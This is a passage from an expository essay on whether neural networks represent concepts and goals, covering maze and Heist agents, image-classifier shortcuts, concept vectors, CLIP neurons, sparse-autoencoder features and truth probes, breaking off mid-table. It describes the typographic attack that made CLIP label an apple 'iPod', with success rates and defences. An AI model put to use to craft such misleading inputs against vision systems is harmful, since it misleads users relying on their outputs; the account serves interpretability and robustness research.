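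A programmer could give the mouse more to represent by changing the game. For example, the reward might be at the yellow patch in some mazes and the blue patch in others, with the colour of the maze's border showing which. To do well, the mouse would have to combine the border with the patches to infer a latent variable, namely which patch was rewarded. If some channel marked that patch whatever its colour, it would be reasonable to say that the channel represented the source of reward, which is about as close to cheese itself as this game allows. Two colours would still be a short list of cues, but the programmer could then add new kinds of cue and see whether the same channel came to use them.

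### Where the mouse goes wrong

Channel 55 marks the cheese even in places where the mouse tends to ignore it, so the failure to pursue the cheese probably arises elsewhere in the network. Another researcher looked for the cause near the end of the network, using two mazes that differed by a single wall. The route to the cheese began with a step up in one maze and a step right in the other. Activations that were similar in both mazes could not encode this difference, but channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed greatly between them.

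When the cheese was in its training region and the activations in channel 121 had a large sum, the way to the cheese was nearly always up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a large sum no longer indicated that the cheese was up. The mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the sum was large, and usually missed the cheese.

Channel 73 played the same role for moving right. The researcher took mazes where the channel's total was large and the mouse was at a decision square. The mouse went right 98% of the time, whether the cheese was in the training region or elsewhere. This was the way to the cheese when it was in the training region, but when it was elsewhere, the mouse's move right led to the cheese in only 33% of mazes and towards the corner in the other 65%.

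The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, which often hinders it in these mazes. It does not show that the mouse became keener on cheese, since weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

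The researcher hypothesizes that many such components each push the mouse in a direction, and the final layers add up the pushes. Some components push toward the cheese and others toward the corner, and the stronger total decides where the mouse goes. That would explain why the mouse's choice depends on several distances at once. But the information is spread over many channels. Setting 16 of the most important ones to zero in one maze had a large effect, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The researcher also left open why "go up" switches on along the route to the corner.

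The network has to turn a location into a route somewhere between channel 55 and these late channels, and nobody has worked out how. Trim and Grayston saw a hint in an early layer, where one pattern seemed to spread from the mouse along the path to its right and another along the path above it, as if the network were marking possible first moves. They describe the patterns as fuzzy and say they need further investigation.

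Researchers have worked out more about a network that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found channels that store future moves. A high activation at a square in the "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The network extends these chains of moves forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a chain and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them.

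*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the work of Mini and colleagues as finding how a network represents concepts without analysing the algorithm it learned. That is fair, and whether the algorithm has been analysed affects what one can say about goals. One can see the Sokoban network use the target square to build a plan, whereas in the mouse one can see only a mark where the cheese is and, much later, a push in some direction. But the Sokoban network need not have a richer idea of its target, because a planner can work backwards from any marked square while representing only its location.

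### An agent that collects keys

The mouse had only one kind of object to find, which may be why its network could have whole channels devoted to that object. In 2026 a master's student examined an agent with several targets. In its game, Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the locks. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the mouse's, for about 800 million steps, until the agent won almost every time.

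The first experiment repeated the same walk through a T-shaped maze four times, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of one arm. The same channels were active for all four objects, although one might expect a channel for each if the network worked like the mouse's. The channels' average activation over the whole grid was higher for some objects than for others. In two of the later convolutional layers, these averages rose and fell almost identically over the walk whichever object was there, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93.

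The student then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time, as it always had in training, where it needed that key to open the first lock. Other agents in earlier experiments had similarly collected keys they had no use for.

If the activation level indicates which object comes next, shifting it should change the agent's target. The student added a single number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. With 4.8 added, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. With 5.8 subtracted, it went to the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze, but extreme shifts made it more likely to collect nothing. In an earlier layer, shifts of only 0.3 were enough to change the target. The gem was the hardest object to steer the agent toward,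 and the best result, 50%, came from shifting the first layer.

The location of the negative values partly explains this. At the start of a game, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. Each time the agent collects an object, the activations around it rise to nearly zero. Over one game, the average activation in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

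Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel averages −12 when the blue key is next and −8 when the green key is next. Adding 4 at the start of the game raises the average from −12 to −8, as if the green key were next, and the agent goes for the green key. This doesn't explain why subtracting leads the agent to the red key, which comes last, and the student is unsure of the reason.

The student tested this more directly by setting activations to zero in selected arms of the cross. The agent always went to an arm with intact activations, although nothing blocked the others. It avoided the zeroed arms even when the student shuffled the objects between arms. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time. These channels therefore seem to represent something like "still somewhere to go" rather than "blue key".

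The network does distinguish the objects. A linear probe on one of the middle layers identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. In the first layer, a probe on all the channels together did no better than chance, yet some individual channels detected a blue key, a red key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. Later layers carried less information about the target and somewhat more about which way to move. But the keys differ only in colour, so these results are compatible with a network that tells colours apart and has learned an order for them.

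The student also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers to check whether the shared channels contained separate features for each object. The autoencoders had four times as many features as the layers had channels, and the agent played about as well on their reconstructions as on the original activations. None of the features represented just one object. Changing a single feature could redirect the agent to different objects depending on the level, just as changing a single channel could. The student concludes that the network encodes its targets in shared channels.

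The student is cautious about the steering results. Most of the successful changes to single channels and features needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. Shifting a whole layer may likewise work through a route that the network doesn't normally use to select a target, and it is hard to predict which object a given shift will lead to. The student gives more weight to the experiments that set values to zero, because zero is within the normal range.

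Most of the results also come from a single saved copy of one network. The overall pattern of negative values appeared in other copies from the same training run, but particular channels changed roles. All the experiments used one game and one small design, and a full-sized network might solve the same game differently. The mouse's network had three times as many convolutional layers as this one, so the number of targets may not explain why the mouse has cheese channels and this agent has no key channels.

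## Image classifiers: captions, textures and concepts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse". It doesn't pursue anything, so it can show how a network might recognise cheese but not how one might seek it. However, researchers have tested classifiers on the same objects in many forms, including sketches, repainted photographs and written words, and have tried far fewer forms with the maze mouse.

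### The horse and the photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of program, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier measures small patterns of light and dark all over a photograph, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up the evidence for each label. The two classifiers were about equally good at finding horses. On a scale where 100 means ranking every horse photo above all the others, the network scored 81.6 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5.

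To find out which parts of a picture mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a label's score back to the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap whose values add up to the original score.

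For one horse photo, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, even though the collection had been a standard benchmark for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Both edits separated the tag from the horse, so together they are good evidence that this classifier relied on the tag.

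Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It showed that the classifier identified horses in four ways: by a horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a tag in an upright photo and by a tag in a wide one. The classifier used similar cues for other objects, recognising boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

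The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so a program filled the margins of each photo by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's answers.

Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

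The network probably avoided the tag because it had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, including zebras and a type of horse. Those pictures gave it ways to recognise a horse without relying on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the PASCAL photos, where the tag was a useful clue.

### A cat with elephant skin

It is harder to say whether a classifier has made a mistake when it recognises an elephant by its skin than when it recognises a horse by a photographer's tag, because the skin is part of the animal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or on shape.

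They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. From 160 photos of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories, they made 1,280 images in which shape and texture could indicate different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks had correctly classified every original picture, so a wrong answer could not be due to a failure to recognise the original object or texture.

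People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The nine experiments had 97 participants in total. The next table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
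| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Networks like these can learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Ordinary photographs had not required networks to use shape, just as the original CoinRun levels had not required agents to seek the coin. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the repainted ones.

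### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give three reasons to doubt this experiment. The textures also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so each picture contained more evidence for the texture's label. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

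Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy fell. They cut pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts. Twenty people saw the same pictures as the networks and chose their answers from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

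| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP's image network | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so design can't explain any difference in how much they rely on local shape.

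The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of a picture's shape information, while the smoothing leaves about 52% of its texture. Accuracy on the smoothed pictures might have fallen further if the smoothing had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Networks did classify everyday photographs better when only shape remained than when only texture did, which supports the researchers' conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges, and that some networks may have trained on similarly altered pictures.

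Both results can be right because the experiments measure different things. Suppose a network needs 1 point of evidence to name an object, and shape supplies 2 points and texture 3. The network can lose either cue and still get the right answer, but it follows texture when the two conflict. An experimenter would conclude that the network doesn't depend on texture if they removed cues, but that it prefers texture if they made the cues conflict.

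More recent work questions how well researchers can separate the two cues at all. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points to images in the original set whose shape or texture is itself ambiguous. The usual measure of shape bias is

nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. It ignores all other answers. A network that gets 800 shapes and 200 textures out of 1,280 has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80 shapes, 20 textures and 1,180 wrong answers.

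In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks that also learned from language followed shape much more often. But convolutional networks need not be biased toward texture, as the repainted pictures and the modern version of ResNet-50 show. Networks trained with language, such as CLIP, come closest to people on these tests.

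Even so, those networks may need more than an outline. *BareBones* (2026) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, on shapes without colour or texture, and all of them did badly. The strongest commercial systems of late 2026 are newer than this test and may do better.

A concept should let a system use whichever cue is informative and rely less on one that has become misleading, so a preference for shape would not in itself bring a network closer to having concepts. Shape is useful for recognising cats but less so for cheese, which people cut into wedges, cubes and slices. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates differ more in surface pattern than in outline. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

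### A direction for stripes

Removing cues from pictures shows what a classifier needs, but not whether it has an internal representation of something like stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test for this. It starts with a linear probe and then measures how what the probe finds relates to the network's answers. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher would do the following:

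1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A few dozen can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra photo, calculate how quickly the network's zebra score h changes as the activations move a small distance along v. This is S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists how quickly h changes with each activation.
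5. Calculate the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has two activations instead of the thousands in a real one, and that their averages are (5, 4) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones. The difference is (4, 3). If the linear classifier's boundary is at right angles to this difference, v is the difference scaled to a length of 1, which is (0.8, 0.6).

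In one zebra photo, raising the first activation slightly increases the zebra score at a rate of 2, and raising the second decreases it at a rate of 1. Then

S = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0

so a little more "stripedness" makes the network more confident that this is a zebra. In another photo the rates are −1 and 1, which gives S = −0.2, so more stripedness makes it less confident. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the final score is 0.9.

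Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs reliably from 0.5. In one well-known network, a vector for dots also scored highly for zebras, but this check removed it, and stripes always mattered most among the concepts that passed.

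They also tested the method where they could check its answers independently. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. If a network still recognised cabs after they removed the captions, it must have been using the picture. The method's scores closely matched the results of this test for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people looked at heatmaps made by two other methods, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is why the edited photographs in the horse study are stronger evidence than its heatmaps.

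An important weakness of the method is that a vector may respond to something that only accompanies the concept. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes. The vector was probably responding partly to suits and ties, so the ranking reflects what was in the CEO pictures but is little evidence that the network represents what a CEO does.

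The same could happen with cheese. If a researcher collected pictures of yellow wedges, the vector might track yellow, and a high score would show only that yellow affects the classification. Adding blue cheese to the examples, and lemons and yellow wax to the comparison pictures, would make colour a poor way to separate the two sets, but the vector could still track plates and cheese knives. Kim and colleagues' method lets researchers compare related concepts directly, such as stripes and dots, which removes anything the two sets share.

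The method has other limits. The final score counts only how often S is positive, not how large it is, so a concept with a tiny positive effect in every photo still gets the maximum score of 1. A linear classifier can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Moving activations along v may produce a pattern that no real picture would cause. Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can test for it, which isn't necessary with sparse autoencoders.

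### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

A stronger sign of a concept would be a single internal state that responds to a thing in very different forms. In 2005, neuroscientists reported cells in people's brains that did this, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP has separate networks for images and text. The researchers studied the image network, so the words its units responded to were in pictures. One unit responded to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to the word "spider". A face-detecting unit in an older network responded to photographs but not significantly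 to drawings or text.

They looked at 50 units from one layer and judged that 76% had a meaning they could identify. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. One unit responded to the color yellow and also to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

That unit responds to yellow in far more forms than the maze agents did when they were responding only to the green channel. But its response to "banana" is a reason for caution, because many of CLIP's units respond to things that people associate with their main subject. A unit for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to breakfast. Goh and colleagues worry that calling these units "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into them, so they compare the units to topics instead. A unit for the topic of cheese might respond to crackers,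 mice and the word "cheddar" without separating cheese from things people mention alongside it.

A network without such a unit may still have the information. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photo was from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but could not find a San Francisco unit. They think the network stores this information across many units.

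### The apple labelled "iPod"

The researchers then taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, its confidence was higher than when it had correctly classified the apple without the label.

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 photos, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a photo as a success if the new label became the most likely one.

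| Words added to the photo | New label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

CLIP associated "meow" with cats and "$$$" with piggy banks, though neither text names the object, so it was not just reading a label and repeating it. The researchers found the piggy bank attack by looking for units that respond to particular text. One such unit responded to piggy banks and to the words "price" and "cheap".

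Misleading words also slow people down. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" is printed in red. CLIP cannot spend more time on harder pictures, and it made many errors when Goh and colleagues gave it a similar test.

Reading "iPod" makes a person think of an iPod too, so the response of CLIP's iPod-related units to the paper is not an error. The error comes later, when the classifier uses evidence that something in the picture is about iPods as evidence that the main object is an iPod. Ana would also think of cheddar if she read "cheddar" on a block of wax, but she could conclude that someone had mislabelled the wax, because she can separate what an object is from what the writing on it refers to.

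Responding to something in many forms is therefore not enough for a concept of it. This meets the first half of the definition, that many cues can activate the representation, but the second half depends on what the system can do with that representation. Dretske's problem also applies, because a unit that responds to photos, drawings and written names of cheese might represent "cheese or a picture of cheese or the word 'cheese'".

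CLIP's units do, however, serve several purposes. CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on, using only a written description of each, and it combines units to do this. For example, Goh and colleagues found that its representation of jealousy is roughly a unit for success plus a unit for grumpiness. This is a limited form of the recombination that Evans required of concepts. But adding units would not capture how things are related. An apple labelled "iPod" and an iPod labelled "apple" would produce the same sum, because both contain the same two ingredients.

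The labelled apple does not prove that CLIP lacks a concept of an apple either. The test's list of options did not include an apple with a piece of paper on it. Others soon found that better-worded options greatly reduced such errors. CLIP must therefore have had information that distinguished a labelled apple from an iPod, but the original test gave it no way to use that information.

Later researchers have tried to make these networks harder to mislead. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) used linear probes to look for the layers and components that read text in images. Another method compares each picture with its mirror image. Flipping a picture hardly changes CLIP's response to objects but does change its response to writing, which helps to separate the two. This method improved accuracy on mislabelled objects in real photographs by about 4%.

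Misleading labels still fool more recent vision-language models, particularly those built on image networks that are easily fooled by them. Handwritten labels have much the same effect as digitally added words. Models with a larger language model attached are misled less often and also understand the text better. The better understanding matters because a system could also resist the "iPod" label by being unable to read it. A system that reads the label and still identifies the apple is doing something closer to what Ana does with the wax.

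## Language models: a concept held, and a concept pursued

The maze mouse learned to recognise the cheese and to run towards it in the same training, so its network only needed to represent cheese as a place to go. A language model, by contrast, first trains on a vast amount of text, and often on images, by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Someone gives it a goal, such as "buy some cheese", only after this training. By then it has been trained on recipes, chemistry lessons and jokes that mention cheese, and a rule about yellow patches would not have helped it predict the next token in any of them.

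Whether a language model has a concept of cheese is a separate question from whether that concept guides what it does when someone sends it to get cheese. Researchers have much better evidence on the first question.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Much of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. For each token, the autoencoder takes the list of activations x and calculates a strength for every feature i:

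fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction in the activations that feature i stands for, and e, c, d and b are all numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

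Suppose a model has only two activations and some subject always produces x = (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild this from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. If it also had the direction (0.6, 0.8), it could use that one alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of only 5λ. Training therefore tends to give a common pattern its own feature. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. With λ = 0.1, the loss is smallest at a strength of 4.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

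In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, which accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

### A bridge, a bug and a sum

One feature was strongly active almost only when the text referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. This feature was the most active on average in each sentence. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. A Greek sentence and a photograph share no visible pattern, so no single surface cue could explain both responses.

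To see whether the model used the feature, the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that later parts of the network respond to the feature in a way that fits its apparent meaning, though the activation was stronger than any real text would produce.

Another feature seemed to respond to errors in computer code, and its tests are closer to those with blue cheese and yellow wax. It was active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme code, but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence about walking directions. It was also active when a program divided by zero, even though every word was spelled correctly.

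Changing this feature also changed what the model wrote. When Templeton and colleagues raised it on a program without mistakes, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the program with "rihgt", the model gave the answer that the program would have produced without the mistake. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly, though this result depended on the prompt's exact wording.

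A third feature responded to addition. It was active on the function name "bar" if the program had defined "bar" to add two numbers, and inactive if "bar" multiplied them. It was active even when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. The name itself doesn't indicate whether the function adds. When the researchers increased the feature's activation while the model evaluated a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

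### The opposite of small

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect each other in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original model's neurons, and used it to work out which features had led to a given answer. Then they tested the explanation by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

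In one case they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. The question has three parts, and they could change each one separately:

| What they changed | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" features replaced with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small", in the language of the question |
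| Features for the size meaning of "small" replaced with ones for the heat meaning of "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the question |
| Features for the language of the question replaced with those for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English questions but also worked in French and Chinese. This is the kind of recombination that Evans required of concepts, and it goes further than adding units together, as CLIP does, because "opposite" is applied to "small" instead of just appearing beside it. For the swap to change the answer, the "synonym" features had to be about four times as active as in a normal question.

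A second case involved a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the input and the output, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

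These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. To check how common shared features are, they compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If one version activates 60 features and the other 50, and 30 are the same, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the network were mostly specific to one language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) similarly finds language-specific features in the last layers that help determine which language a model writes in.

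Later, the same company's researchers noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text, which might have meant that stray activations were accumulating. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a check with paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences of a pair usually shared more features than the first. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences usually shared fewer, which stray activations would not explain. The model probably forms a fuller representation of the subject as it processes more of the text.

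### Why a cheese feature might ignore cheddar

A language model may well treat cheddar as cheese even if it has a feature that is active on brie, gouda and feta but not on cheddar.

Suppose the model has one direction for cheese, (1, 0), and another for cheddar in particular, (0, 1). Text about brie gives activations of (1, 0), and text about cheddar gives (1, 1), because the model treats cheddar as cheese. An autoencoder with exactly those two directions has to use both for cheddar, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it replaced the cheddar direction with (1, 1), it could rebuild the cheddar activations from that feature alone. The penalty would then be about 1.41λ, because (1, 1) has a length of about 1.41, and no other penalty would rise. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "cheese" feature doesn't activate on cheddar because the cheddar feature already includes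 the cheese direction.

Researchers call this feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates it in a toy model where the true features are known and one occurs only when another does. The autoencoder's feature for the general property switched off whenever the specific one was present. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss in this arrangement. The same pattern had already appeared in the paper's experiments on real language models, in features that seemed to mean "starts with" some letter. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, gives the hypothetical example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

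Absorption complicates the question about concepts because it occurs when a general category contains more specific ones, as cheese includes cheddar and mammals include pigs. A test that looks for one internal state responding to every form of cheese could therefore fail because of the researcher's instrument. Templeton and colleagues also found it much harder to measure whether a feature responds to everything it should than whether it responds only to what it should, so their results might not reveal cases where a feature fails to respond.

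The labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones and most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and they argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have the most effect on what the model does. That argument seems to justify the experiments better than it justifies the name.

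### Back to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. Many neurons, which here means units in the part of each layer that processes each token separately, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. When Templeton and colleagues looked for neurons that matched their autoencoders' features, the best match for 82% of the features had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

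In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

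On this account, most of the jobs that seemed unrelated had grown out of earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that is typical, these neurons start with a surface cue and learn during training to detect other cues for the same subject, which is roughly what Dretske required of a creature that represents distal objects. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how weak an activation one includes.

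Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But they accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

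inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models and found a complication. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Each of those neurons might be easy to describe, and the whole calculation could still be very hard to follow. Some tasks need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

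In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one of their examples, though, the one thing a neuron adds is a name. This neuron, in a Llama model, adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A "cheese" neuron of this sort would be active both when the text is about cheddar and when a photographer is about to tell people to smile.

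Neurons have one clear advantage over features here. They are part of the model, so if a neuron does not activate on cheddar, the training of a second network cannot be the cause. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they were about as good for steering a model's behaviour.

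### The probe that could not handle "not"

The clearest case of a linear probe following a correlate of its target involves truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish true sentences from false ones, and it did well on subjects outside its training data. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested probes of this kind on simple negations. A probe that detected truth should easily have classified "Paris is not the capital of Japan" as true, but the probes did badly on such sentences, and some did worse than guessing.

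A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's activations contain two quantities, g and p. g is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. p has the same sign as g for sentences without the word "not", and the opposite sign for sentences with it.

| Sentence | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| Brie is a cheese (true) | 1 | 1 |
| Brie is a fish (false) | −1 | −1 |
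| Brie is not a fish (true) | 1 | −1 |
| Brie is not a cheese (false) | −1 | 1 |

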